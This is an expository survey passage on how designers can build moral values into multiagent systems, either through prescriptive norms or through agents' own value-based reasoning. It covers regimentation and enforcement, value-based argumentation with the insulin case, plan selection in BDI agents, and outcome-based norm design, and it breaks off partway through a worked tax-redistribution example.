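# Building moral values into multiagent systems through prescriptive norms or through agents' own reasoning

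## Agents, values and norms

A multiagent system is a group of agents, at least some of them software, that act in a shared environment. An agent is anything that perceives part of its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a warehouse robot, a program that bids in auctions, or a person who uses the same platform. What each agent achieves depends on what the others do, so a system can produce wasteful or unfair results even when every agent does its own job well. A designer who wants the results to respect moral values can write those values into each agent's reasoning, or set rules for the whole system that steer the agents towards good outcomes regardless of how each one reasons. Researchers have worked on both approaches, and some argue that a designer needs to combine them.

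The choice matters less when one team builds every agent, because that team can read and change the code. In an open system, the host did not build the agents. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, describes open systems as ones whose components nobody knows in advance and whose membership can change. Different people write the agents, in different languages, to serve different parties, and no component can access another's internal state.

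In an online market, for example, the operator runs the site, while buyers and sellers bring their own software and come and go as they like. The operator sees bids, messages and payments, but not the agents' code, goals, preferences and reasoning, or the weights of any neural network they contain. So it cannot check whether a new bidding program takes fairness into account at all, or repair one that doesn't. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS* (short for multiagent systems), add that some of the agents may be malicious and others incompetent. In commerce, a person or firm is usually responsible for what each agent does, but that helps only after somebody has noticed the damage.

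### What counts as a value

A value is an abstract standard, such as equality or fairness, that people use to judge actions and outcomes. Much of the computing literature on values draws on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists six features that all values share: they are beliefs tied to emotion; they refer to desirable goals; they hold across particular actions and situations; they serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events; people rank them by importance; and this ranking guides what people do, since most actions involve more than one value. The European Social Survey (2023), a cross-national study of public attitudes, uses the same conception for its questions on values and gives social equality, fairness and helpfulness as examples. Schwartz's theory also identifies ten broad values, including security, achievement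 and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle according to which ones conflict. For instance, pursuing power often conflicts with universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare.

Computer scientists have adopted only parts of this account. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, omit the link to feeling and keep four features: values are concepts or beliefs, they transcend specific situations, they refer to desirable goals or behaviours, and they serve as criteria for evaluation. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, give more weight to the ranking of values. They assume that each society adopts a finite set of values, orders them by importance and designs its rules to match, while individuals may order them differently. A value system is a set of values together with such an order or with numerical weights.

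An abstract value is of little use to a program until someone specifies what it means in a particular case. Montes and Sierra make values concrete by treating them as goals that depend on context. Equality, for example, can mean the effective redistribution of wealth in tax policy and an even split of the chores between partners at home. A program can then measure how far the system has reached the goal. Sierra and colleagues treat equality between men and women similarly. A person who holds this value will prefer a state of the world in which both receive the same salaries and the same parental leave, but the value gives that person no preference about whether engineers earn between 40,000 and 50,000 euros.

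This step makes values computable, but it also gives considerable power to whoever takes it. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that their approach gives the system's designer complete control over what a value means, and that the agents do not learn to interpret it. Two people who both endorse equality may disagree about whether redistribution or a single tax rate serves it better, but the system applies whichever interpretation the designer has written into the goal.

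### Norms, conventions and two ways to secure compliance

A prescriptive norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that a designer or authority sets. For example, a library may require readers to return books within two weeks. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that spreads through a population without anyone imposing it, such as greeting everyone at the start of a meeting. Montes and Sierra use the word "norm" on its own only for prescriptions. A convention can still become a prescriptive norm, and *Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) discusses how a designer can turn behaviour that agents already follow implicitly into an explicit norm.

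Schwartz observes that norms usually concern specific actions, objects or situations, whereas values apply across them. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, call values intrinsic motivators and norms extrinsic ones. They point out that the two can conflict, as when a rule makes vaccination mandatory for someone whose values oppose it.

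A norm can change the result of an action without changing anything inside an agent. In an example from Sierra and colleagues, a worker in a world without taxes receives a salary and keeps all of it. If a norm imposes a 20% income tax, the same action leads to a different state, in which the worker keeps 80% of the salary and the rest can go elsewhere. A normative system is the set of norms in force, with a fixed value for every parameter, such as the tax rate or the size of a fine.

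Norms have no effect if agents ignore them, so a designer can either regiment or enforce them. Regimentation makes the forbidden action impossible, while enforcement leaves it possible but detects and sanctions it. Noriega and colleagues credit this distinction to the logicians Jones and Sergot, and call the second approach "regulation". They give an example from banking. A bank uses regimentation when its software prevents an account from going below zero. It cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, so it has to use enforcement and respond to the bad cheque afterwards.

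Some norms cannot be regimented, that is, made impossible to break, so the designer has to rely on enforcement. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre note in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that a library cannot regiment the return of its books, because no mechanism will make readers bring them back. Where designers do have a choice, the paper describes the usual view that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. People who write rules have limited foresight, and a rule that nobody can break is hard to live with when it turns out to be wrong. Enforcement is difficult too, because agents gain by breaking the norm if the sanction is too low, while an agent that has already broken it once has nothing more to lose if the sanction is too high.

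Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the extreme case of enforcement, in which the probability of detection is 1. However, certain detection amounts to regimentation only if the system blocks the action on the spot or sets the sanction above anything the agent could gain. Suppose an agent that cares only about its own payoff gains *g* by breaking a norm and loses *S* if detected, which happens with probability *p*. It breaks the norm whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *S*. With a gain of 10, a fine of 15 and inspections that catch half of all violations, the expected fine is 7.5, so the agent breaks the norm. Perfect detection would make it comply, but if the fine were only 8, it would break the norm even then.

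All of this depends on watching what agents do. In the design that Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, agents reason privately about whether to obey, and the governing side must infer the kind of disobedience from their observable behaviour.

### From traffic rules to moral values

Norms entered the field as a way to keep robots from colliding. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a plan at Stanford to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department, so no one programmer could control them all. If the robots had to negotiate every encounter or appeal to a central controller, the messages might overwhelm the system. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead proposed a "social law" that every robot keep to the right of the path, which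 prevents head-on collisions without negotiation. They also call this rule a convention, but because a designer sets it in advance, it is a prescriptive norm in the sense above.

They define a social law as a set of pairs, each containing an action and the condition under which the law forbids it. The law must forbid enough to stop agents from obstructing one another, but not so much that they can't get anything done. Two traffic laws for robots on an *n* × *n* grid differ in how much they restrict movement. The strict law keeps every robot moving along a single snaking route that passes through every cell. Robots never collide, even without sensors, but one may have to travel round the whole grid, about *n*² steps, to reach a neighbouring cell. The looser law assumes that robots can sense their immediate neighbours. It lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid, sets priorities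 at the junctions and lets each robot plan its own route. If the robots are few relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes roughly *t* + 2*n*.

Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if it lets every agent get from any state in a chosen set of important states to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. They proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is in general NP-complete, so no known method solves all such problems quickly, but the designer can do this work once, in advance.

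The theory assumed that agents would obey the laws, and Shoham and Tennenholtz ended by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) took up part of that question in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*. If each agent has a different designer, some laws will be irrational to follow. Tennenholtz studied encounters between two cautious agents, each of which tries to maximize its worst possible payoff. A social law is stable if neither agent can improve that guaranteed payoff by breaking the law while the other obeys it. Some encounters have a stable law that permits several actions but none that dictates a single action to each agent. Others have no stable law, so a designer who wants compliance must change the payoffs or make violations impossible.

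Electronic institutions, the software counterparts of human institutions such as auction houses, took the second approach. The standard example is the Spanish fish market, which d'Inverno and colleagues divide into "scenes" for delivering fish, registering buyers, bidding and paying. Each scene has a protocol that fixes which messages an agent in a given role may send at each point, and further rules govern how agents move between scenes. Agents still decide for themselves whether to bid and how much.

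In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) present software for running such institutions. They assume that agents written by different people cannot be expected to follow the rules, so agents in AMELI never interact directly. Every message passes through the software, which applies regimentation by blocking any message that the protocol does not allow at that moment. AMELI also records the obligations that arise when a message commits its sender to sending others later. The software does not need access to the agents' internal workings. Its rules keep an auction orderly but do not measure whether the results are fair.

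Norms were later used to carry moral values, a use that Montes and Sierra still described as recent in 2022. This changes what a designer has to know, because a collision is easy to recognise, but what counts as a failure of equality depends on the goal the designer has chosen to represent equality. Montes and Sierra therefore treat alignment with a value as a property of the norms. They assess it by the outcomes the norms produce, and use a computer to search for the norms that score best.

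In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) apply the older institutional idea to agents built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They argue that training cannot guarantee how such agents will behave once they act in the world. They propose a public set of rules under which an agent would move between standings such as "active", "warning" and "suspended" according to its observable conduct. The same rules would apply to any agent, whatever its internal design.

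### The trade-off as Montes and Sierra state it

Value-based practical reasoning is an alternative to norms in which an agent chooses what to do by weighing the values that each action promotes or demotes. One form of it, value-based argumentation, represents the choice as a set of competing arguments. According to Montes and Sierra, these methods easily provide explainability and transparency. Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a particular action or rule that a person can understand, and transparency is the openness of rules, records or reasoning to inspection. If the agent's program explicitly lists the values and their order, a person can read them, and the agent can name the value that decided its choice. Montes and Sierra add that these methods require a large amount of explicitly encoded information and complete access to the agent's inner workings. The host of an open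 platform often lacks that access, so they propose using norms instead.

This claim comes from a review of earlier work. Montes and Sierra did not test the two approaches against each other, and some parts of the claim are better supported than others. The point about access follows almost from the definition of an open system, since an operator cannot install a way of reasoning in a program it has no access to. The point about explanation fits agents with hand-written reasoning, but an agent whose choices come from trained weights may not give a reliable account of the values behind them. Transparency is also not obviously unique to value-based reasoning, since Pierucci and colleagues claim it for published rules, which an auditor can read without seeing any agent's code.

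It is also uncertain how far norms free the designer from having to know the agents. Montes and Sierra assume regimentation in their worked example, a small society that collects and redistributes taxes. They explain that this spares them from modelling how the agents make decisions. But under enforcement, the effect of a fine depends on how agents respond to it, so a designer who wants to predict what the norms will lead to needs at least a rough model of what the agents want.

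## Values inside the agent's reasoning

A designer who builds the agents does not have to guess what they want, and can give them values to reason with. The main argument for doing so is that rules written in advance cannot fit every situation, while an agent that weighs values can consider the particular case. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, take this view from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that people think hard about particular moral problems and then turn the answers into principles for everyday use. On this account, norms result from moral reasoning, and an agent that can only follow norms relies on reasoning that somebody else has done.

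Their example, which legal philosophers had already debated, concerns two diabetics. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. Carla has some at her house, which Hal can break in and take. She will need it too, but not at once, so she survives if either of them has the money to replace it in time. Atkinson and Bench-Capon look for a law that suits every combination of rich and poor. If the law obliges Hal to take the insulin, Carla may die when only he has money, because nothing makes him pay. If it forbids him to take the insulin without paying, he dies when only Carla has money, although both could have lived. A third law permits him to take it and requires him to pay if he can. This produces the best available outcome every time, but when both have money it leaves Hal poorer rather than Carla. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that a lawmaker who wants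 to favour neither party can only permit Hal to take the insulin and permit him to pay, and must then trust him not to be selfish.

This supports putting values in agents less than it first seems to, because the third law does nearly everything one could ask. Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that a legislature might tolerate the law's small bias. Still, the lawmaker must either settle a question that could be left to Hal or rely on his decency. In a simulation that Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe, the state became a third agent that could hand out insulin and fine Hal. A state that ranked its citizens' lives above its own resources kept everyone alive. But because Carla's life was no longer in danger, Hal then stopped compensating her voluntarily unless he ranked her interests above his own.

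Another argument for agents reasoning about values is that people disagree about what matters. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* draws on the philosopher John Searle's point that perfectly rational people with the same information can still disagree about what to do, because they want different futures. A choice between equality and economic growth, unlike a question of fact, may have no single right answer. A rule imposes one answer on everybody, whereas each agent could act on the priorities of the person it serves. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues argue in *No Pizza for You* that an agent needs to understand its user's value priorities to give adequate support, and should be able to explain its decisions in terms of the values involved.

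### When one argument defeats another

In Dung's standard model of argumentation, published in 1995, a framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. An attack always succeeds unless some other argument defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, objected that moral and political debates do not work like this. One person wants higher income tax because it promotes equality, and another opposes it because enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept that the other has a point and still keep their position, because they rank the two values differently.

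Bench-Capon therefore attached a value to each argument and had each audience, meaning any person or agent who judges the arguments, rank the values. If argument *A* attacks argument *B*, *A* defeats *B* unless the audience ranks *B*'s value above *A*'s. The attack therefore succeeds if both arguments have the same value or values of equal rank. Statements of fact have the value truth, which every audience must rank first, so that no agent can dismiss a fact because it dislikes the consequences.

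A program finds what an audience should accept by first deleting every attack that fails. It then accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, discards the arguments that those defeat, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The result is a preferred extension, a largest possible set of arguments that the audience can hold together and defend against all others. If no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value, each strict order of values gives exactly one such set, and the program finds it quickly. Deciding whether any order would make a given argument acceptable is a much harder, NP-complete problem.

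### States, joint actions and labels

An agent that has to produce its own arguments needs a model of what its actions lead to. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, took over a structure that Wooldridge and van der Hoek had used to study norms as constraints on what agents may do, and added values to it. The extended system has these parts:

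- a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, with a list of the basic facts that hold in each;
- a set of agents, each with its own actions, and a precondition for every action that says in which states the agent can perform it;
- joint actions, each of which combines one action from every agent;
- a transition function τ, where τ(*q*, *j*) is the state that follows when the agents perform joint action *j* in state *q*;
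- a set of values and a labelling function δ, where δ(*q*, *q*′, *v*) is + if moving from state *q* to state *q*′ promotes value *v*, − if it demotes *v*, and = if it does neither.

Transitions correspond to joint actions because one agent alone can rarely determine what happens next. "Joint" means only that the agents act at the same time, whether or not they cooperate.

The model of the insulin case records whether each person has insulin, has money and is alive. Nobody dies while holding insulin, so each person can be in six conditions, which gives 36 states for the pair. Hal can take Carla's insulin, compensate her or do nothing, and Carla can buy insulin or do nothing. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use two values for each person. Dying demotes that person's "life", and running out of money demotes their "freedom", meaning their ability to act. If Hal has no insulin and does nothing, he dies,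 so the transition has a minus for his life.

### The argument scheme and its critical questions

The agent turns transitions into arguments by filling in an argument scheme: in circumstances *R*, perform action *A*, to reach new circumstances *S*, which achieve goal *G* and promote value *V*. *R* is the starting state, *A* is the agent's own part in a joint action, and *S* is the state that τ gives. *G* is a fact that changes between the two states, and *V* is a value marked with a plus for that transition. With a negative version of the scheme, the agent argues for an action on the grounds that it avoids a state that would demote a value.

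An argument of this kind is presumptive, which means that it stands until someone raises a critical question that it cannot answer. There are 17 of these questions, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon sort them into three stages of reasoning:

- Problem formulation. Eight questions challenge the model itself. They ask, for instance, whether the action is possible, whether it has the stated consequences, whether the goal really promotes the value, and whether the value is a legitimate one.
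- Epistemic reasoning. One question asks whether the circumstances are what the agent believes them to be, and another asks whether the other agents will do their part in the joint action.
- Action selection. Seven questions compare options. They ask whether the agent could promote the same value in another way, whether the action has a side effect that demotes this value or a different one, and whether it rules out something else worth doing.

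Each question has an exact counterpart in the transition system. For example, to test whether an action has a side effect that demotes another value, a program checks whether the same transition is marked with a minus for any other value. If it is, the program has a new argument against the action, based on that value. The value order then determines whether that argument succeeds.

### Hal's decision under opposite value orders

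Suppose neither Hal nor Carla has money. The argument for Hal taking Carla's insulin is that he has no insulin and would otherwise die, which would demote the value of life for him. The argument against is that Carla could not replace the insulin and would die, which would demote the value of life for her. The second argument attacks the first, and no argument defeats the second, because every reply requires Hal or Carla to have money.

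If Hal ranks his own life above Carla's, the objection does not defeat the argument for taking the insulin, because he prefers the value behind that argument. He takes the insulin and Carla dies. The objection remains in the set of accepted arguments, since nothing has defeated it, but Hal does not act on it. If he ranks Carla's life above his own, the objection defeats the argument for taking the insulin, so he does nothing and dies. The two cases have the same facts, available actions and arguments, and differ only in how Hal orders the two values.

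If Hal ranks the two lives equally, the attack also succeeds, so he should leave the insulin where it is. This result depends partly on how Atkinson and Bench-Capon drew the attacks. If the two arguments attacked each other, a tie would leave both choices open. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) adds probabilities to a version of the case. Without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each time step and Carla has a 0.1 chance. After a delivery, Hal replaces any insulin he took. When the lives count equally, the planning program chooses theft because Hal is in greater danger. When one life has absolute priority, its result matches the argument-based analysis. Hal takes any chance of saving himself if his life comes first, and waits at home if Carla's does. Plus and minus signs cannot express the difference between a 0.6 and a 0.1 chance of death, which decides the case when the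 lives count equally.

The full analysis uses 13 arguments and five value orders. The table shows what Hal does under each order if he knows who has money. "Pays" means he compensates Carla.

| Hal's value order, highest first | Neither has money | Only Carla has money | Only Hal has money | Both have money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: his life, his freedom, her life, her freedom | takes it | takes it | takes it, does not pay | takes it, does not pay |
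| Self-interested: his life, her life, his freedom, her freedom | takes it | takes it | takes it and pays | takes it, does not pay |
| Equal: both lives, then both freedoms | leaves it | takes it | takes it and pays | takes it, may or may not pay |
| Noble: her life, his life, her freedom, his freedom | leaves it | takes it | takes it and pays | takes it and pays |
| Sacrificial: her life, her freedom, his life, his freedom | leaves it | leaves it | takes it only if he pays | takes it only if he pays |

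In practice Hal knows how much money he has but not how much Carla has. Atkinson and Bench-Capon count an action as justified only if the argument for it survives in every situation the agent might be in. A penniless Hal with the noble order should take the insulin if Carla can afford more and leave it if she cannot, so he cannot decide from his values alone. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it excusable in that position, though not morally correct, because he would leave it in both situations only if he ranked Carla's money above his own life.

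The choice of values can matter as much as their order. When Bench-Capon first analysed the case, he used only two values, life and property, and did not distinguish Hal's life from Carla's. The argument that Hal must replace the insulin then held whichever value came first. Bench-Capon called such arguments objectively acceptable, because people have to accept them however they rank the values. In the later model, which treats each person's life and freedom as separate values, a selfish Hal does not have to replace the insulin. "Objectively" therefore means only that the conclusion holds under every ordering of the values the designer listed.

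### Goals that explain the labels

In this first version, the designer marked each transition with a plus or a minus, and the model contained no reason for the mark. A goal was also a fixed list of facts, so there was only one way to achieve it. In *States, Goals and Values*, a 2014 workshop paper that became a journal article in 2016, Atkinson and Bench-Capon separated three levels that the earlier work had not distinguished. Someone who walks into a bar on a hot day may want to be happier, to quench their thirst, and to have a pint of lager. Happiness is the value, quenching thirst is the goal, and having the lager is one of several circumstances that would achieve the goal. The same goal can also serve a different value, such as survival when conditions are more extreme.

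The revision adds two small logic programs to the transition system. One defines terms. For instance, in a model of two trains whose tracks share a tunnel, "crash" means that both trains are in the tunnel. The other replaces the hand-written labels with rules that compare the state before an action with the state after it. The comparison yields four types of goal: an achievement goal makes something true, a remedy goal makes something false, a maintenance goal keeps something true, and an avoidance goal keeps something false. In the insulin case, every label for Hal's life could come from a single rule that a transition demotes this value if Hal is alive before it and dead after it. Values belong to transitions because whether an outcome promotes a value depends on the state before it. Ending up with $100, for example, promotes wealth only for someone who had less to begin with.

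In the revised version, agents can disagree about the rules as well as about the order of values. For example, Mary and Jane are each offered a better-paid job that would take them away from their partners. They agree on the facts and both value money, their relationship and happiness. But Jane's rule is that success promotes happiness, while Mary's is that separation demotes it. Jane accepts the job, and Mary declines it if she ranks happiness above money. In the earlier version, they would only have had different labels. In the revised one, Mary can question Jane's rule by asking whether Jane will be happy in a long-distance relationship.

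A designer therefore cannot predict what an agent will do from its value order alone. *States, goals and values* also notes that people tend to mind losses more than they welcome equal gains. An agent built to imitate this could consider possible losses first and use its value order only to break ties. A loss-averse Mary would stay at home even if she preferred money to happiness.

### Allowing for what other agents may do

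The most troublesome question was whether other agents would do their part. To answer it, an agent had to assume what the others believed, what they valued, how they ranked those values and what they assumed about one another. In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (2018), Atkinson and Bench-Capon presented a method that uses only the agent's own beliefs and preferences.

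The agent gives each value a numerical weight instead of just a rank. The utility *u* of a joint action is the sum, over all values, of the weight times the extent to which the joint action promotes the value, with demotion counting as negative. For each of its own actions, the agent picks out the joint action it hopes for, which has probability *p*, and assumes that the worst alternative happens otherwise:

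expected utility = *p* × *u*(hoped-for outcome) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(worst outcome)

Because the formula assumes the worst, it gives a lower bound on what the agent can expect.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the method with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player nothing. Atkinson and Bench-Capon measure gains and losses relative to 1, the least that a defector can receive. For an agent that values only its own money, cooperating is worth 2 if the other player cooperates and −1 if not. Defecting is worth 4 or 0 in the same cases, so it is better however likely the other player is to cooperate.

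Now suppose that the agent gives the other player's money half the weight of its own. Cooperating is worth 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 if the other player cooperates and −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 if not. Defecting is worth 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 if the other player cooperates and 0 if not. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, the expected utility is 1 + 2*p* for cooperating and 3.5*p* for defecting. These are equal when *p* is about 0.67, so the agent should cooperate below that probability and defect above it. Cooperating with a defector is worthwhile because the agent loses 1 but values the other player's gain of 4 at 2. If the agent also feels guilt about defecting on a cooperator, with a weight of 1, cooperation becomes the better choice at every probability.

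The result depends on the weights. By the same arithmetic, and leaving guilt aside, an agent that weights the other player's money below 0.25 should always defect, and one that weights it above two thirds should always cooperate. Between those figures, the decision depends on how likely the agent thinks the other player is to cooperate. Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn these possibilities into new argument schemes, which let an agent argue that an action is better at every probability, that its expected utility is always positive, or that it is better when the probability lies in a certain range. An opponent can then object that a value is missing or that one is weighted too heavily.

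They also applied the method to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and, if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People offer about 40% on average, far more than self-interest would suggest, and behaviour differs widely between societies. The method can reproduce these patterns with six values, including generosity, equality and each player's contentment. However, six adjustable weights can fit many patterns, so the result shows that the method can represent such behaviour but is weaker evidence that people reason this way.

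### Choosing plans in belief-desire-intention agents

The examples so far mostly concern a single choice, but an agent usually needs a sequence of actions to complete a task. Many agent programs organise these actions with the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces it to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described people as planning agents. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about the world, desires are the states it wants to bring about, and intentions are what it is actually pursuing. Rao and Georgeff later formalised these notions in logic, and a family of programming languages uses them as data structures.

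A BDI agent normally chooses its plans from a library supplied by a programmer. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes each entry in the library as a rule that a certain plan is a reasonable way to achieve a certain goal when a certain condition holds. For example, walking to a place is reasonable if it is nearby. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) calls this condition a guard, because it must hold before the agent can apply the plan. The agent selects a plan that suits its goals and beliefs and adds it to its current intentions. A plan can contain actions, changes to the agent's beliefs, and subgoals, for which the agent must select further plans.

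An agent often has several plans that serve the same goal and pass their guards, so it needs a way to choose between them. A programmer can fix the order in advance, but then the program doesn't record the reasons for it. Cranefield and colleagues instead have the agent use values to choose the plan that best fits its user's priorities.

Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, show how arguments about values can select among whole plans. Their method addresses the same choice, though it does not use the BDI architecture as such. In their example, a robot can take three routes to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. The first cuts through a neighbour's garden, which demotes the neighbour's privacy. The second keeps to the ordinary path, which promotes privacy, but crosses the road away from the crosswalk, which demotes safety. The third keeps to the path and uses the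 crosswalk, which promotes privacy and safety, but leads through water, which demotes the robot's good condition.

Each value a plan promotes gives an argument for it, and each value it demotes gives an argument against it. Arguments for different plans attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same plan. Suppose the robot ranks safety first, its own condition second and privacy last. No argument supports the garden route. The only argument for crossing away from the crosswalk comes from privacy, so safety defeats it. The third route would get the robot wet, which gives an argument against it, but the robot ranks safety above its own condition, so that attack fails and the robot walks through the water.

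The same definitions give different decisions when the robot ranks its values differently. If it ranks its condition first, privacy second and safety last, it stays dry and crosses away from the crosswalk. If it ranks its condition first, safety second and privacy last, it accepts no argument in favour of any of its three plans to reach the pharmacy, so a designer would have to add a fallback.

In *States, goals and values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use values for more than choosing among ready-made plans. A conventional BDI agent starts with desires that nobody can question. Their agent derives its desires from its values. It looks for actions that would achieve a goal and so promote a value, treats these as candidate intentions, and chooses among them using its ordering of those values. If asked why it wants something, the agent can name the value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the values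 themselves as given.

### What the designer has to supply

All this requires a lot of information. In the insulin case, Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 24 transitions that can follow Hal's loss of his supply. Labelling each one for four values takes 96 labels, most of them neutral. About four rules like those in the 2016 revision, one for each value, could replace these labels, but someone still has to write the rules and the definitions behind them.

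Even the 36 states were too few for a working simulation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon had to record whether the chemist was open, because Hal could buy insulin if it was. They also had to distinguish good health from a critical condition, and having just enough money from having plenty. These changes raise the number of possible states, counted as before, to as many as 450 for two people and one theft. A designer can simplify the model, but may lose something that matters. *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) uses the same case with only two actions, taking the insulin and not taking it, so compensation is no longer a separate option for Hal.

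The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of *n* agents has *m* actions, there are *mⁿ* joint actions, so ten agents with three actions each have 59,049. The 2018 method reduces the number of cases to consider by grouping all the joint actions in which an agent's own action leads to the same outcome. The agent then needs an estimate of how likely it is to get the outcome it wants.

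More agents also mean more points of view. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) represents each agent's own view of whether a fact promotes or violates a value for that agent. With 20 relevant facts, five values and ten agents, there are 1,000 possible reasons to assess before argumentation begins, although the framework keeps only those with a strong enough effect on the value.

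The designer also has to choose the values and rank them for each agent. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that general lists of values, such as Schwartz's, often suit a particular problem poorly, and that researchers commonly draw up a new list for each problem. There are 24 ways to rank four values without ties, and 720 ways to rank six. The 2018 method also requires numerical weights, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma a modest change in one weight reversed the decision.

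A language model can remove the need to label every transition by hand. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes a system in which a language model is instructed to evaluate an agent's proposed plans. The model reads the agent's value preferences and internal state, along with the state of the world, then compares the plans' estimated value gains, picks one and gives its reasons. The agent still needs value preferences, and because the model estimates what each plan promotes at the moment of choice, a designer cannot check those estimates in advance the way they could check a table of labels.

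## Designing norms by the outcomes they produce

A designer who cannot read or change the agents can still simulate different sets of rules and keep the set that leads to the best results. This requires a measure of how well a result serves a value. Montes and Sierra started from the formal model of Sierra and colleagues, changed what it measures, and added a search for the norms that score highest. They judge a norm only by its consequences, whereas other researchers assume which values a norm supports.

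### Scoring changes or scoring end states

Sierra and colleagues represent a value as an agent's preference between two states of the world, on a scale from -1 to 1, where a positive number means the agent prefers the second state. To measure how well a norm aligns with the value, they average the agent's preference over every transition in all the sequences possible under the norm. There are usually too many sequences to list, so they propose randomly sampling sequences of a fixed length.

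Sierra and colleagues use the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with taxes. Both players receive 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 9 and the other player nothing. One norm is a flat tax of a third on every gain. Another is a graduated tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from smaller gains. An agent with a strict view of equality measures inequality as the gap between the players' total gains, divided by the larger total. Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 sequences of ten games. When one player always made the same move and the other moved at random, the graduated tax was best aligned with this view of equality. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the ratio unchanged. A more moderate agent, which welcomes equality only if its own gain does not fall, usually found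 the three options equally good. In this model, a norm's alignment depends on whose understanding of the value the designer uses.

A formula that averages changes can also produce a misleading zero. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies the same kind of formula to a car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays safe throughout, so nothing changes and the norm scores 0 for safety, the same as a norm with no bearing on safety. "Drive fast when safe" scores about -0.22, so the formula ranks the two norms correctly, but a designer can't tell from the zero that the car was safe all along.

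In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) scored the state at the end of a sequence, whereas the original model scored the changes along it. They also scored that state from the viewpoint of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, instead of combining the preferences of individual agents. They considered the second change more significant because values then serve as standards for judging legislation and no longer have to belong to anyone in the system. This suits an open system, since the examiner does not have to know what the agents care about. However, the examiner must see the outcome for everyone, which Montes and Sierra thought reasonable for tax agencies that already monitor income.

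### The alignment formula

The full method, published in 2022, uses states and joint actions in the same sense as Atkinson and Bench-Capon's transition system. In a tax system, a state records how much every agent owns. The method adds these terms:

- A path is a sequence of transitions from the starting state. Its outcome is the last state it reaches.
- A parametric norm is a rule with adjustable numbers, such as an income tax whose rates are still blank. Filling in every number in every norm gives one normative system, *N*. All the ways of filling them in make up the space that the designer searches.
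- The semantics function of a value *v*, written *f*ᵥ, gives each state a score from -1, if the state strongly opposes the value, to 1, if it strongly promotes it.

Norms rule out some transitions and change the results of others, so they affect which paths the system can take. The alignment of a normative system with a value is the expected score of the final state:

alignment of *N* with *v* = E[*f*ᵥ(final state of a path under *N*)]

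E is the probability-weighted average over all possible paths. Montes and Sierra estimate it by simulating many paths of the same length and averaging the scores of their final states. Every score lies between -1 and 1, so with 500 paths the standard error is at most about 0.045. Differences of a few hundredths between two normative systems may therefore be due to chance.

Because only the final state counts, two paths that end in the same state get the same score, even if the poorest agents had nothing for most of one of them. The score also depends on the length of the path, so a policy that scores well after ten steps may score worse after twenty. Montes and Sierra mention that one could instead score every state along the way and take the average or the minimum. A designer worried about temporary hardship could use the minimum without changing the rest of the method.

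### A society that collects and redistributes taxes

The worked example has 200 agents, each with a random initial wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the simulation ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Ten agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying, and the other 190 always pay. Four norms govern each step:

- Collection sets a tax rate for each fifth of the population, as a share of wealth.
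- Redistribution sets the share of the common fund that each fifth gets back. The fund first grows by 5%, the shares must add up to 100%, and the members of a fifth divide their share equally.
- Detection sets the probability of catching each evader, up to a limit of 50%, which reflects the difficulties of real tax authorities.
- The fine sets what a caught evader pays on top of the tax it owed. Nobody can lose more than everything they have.

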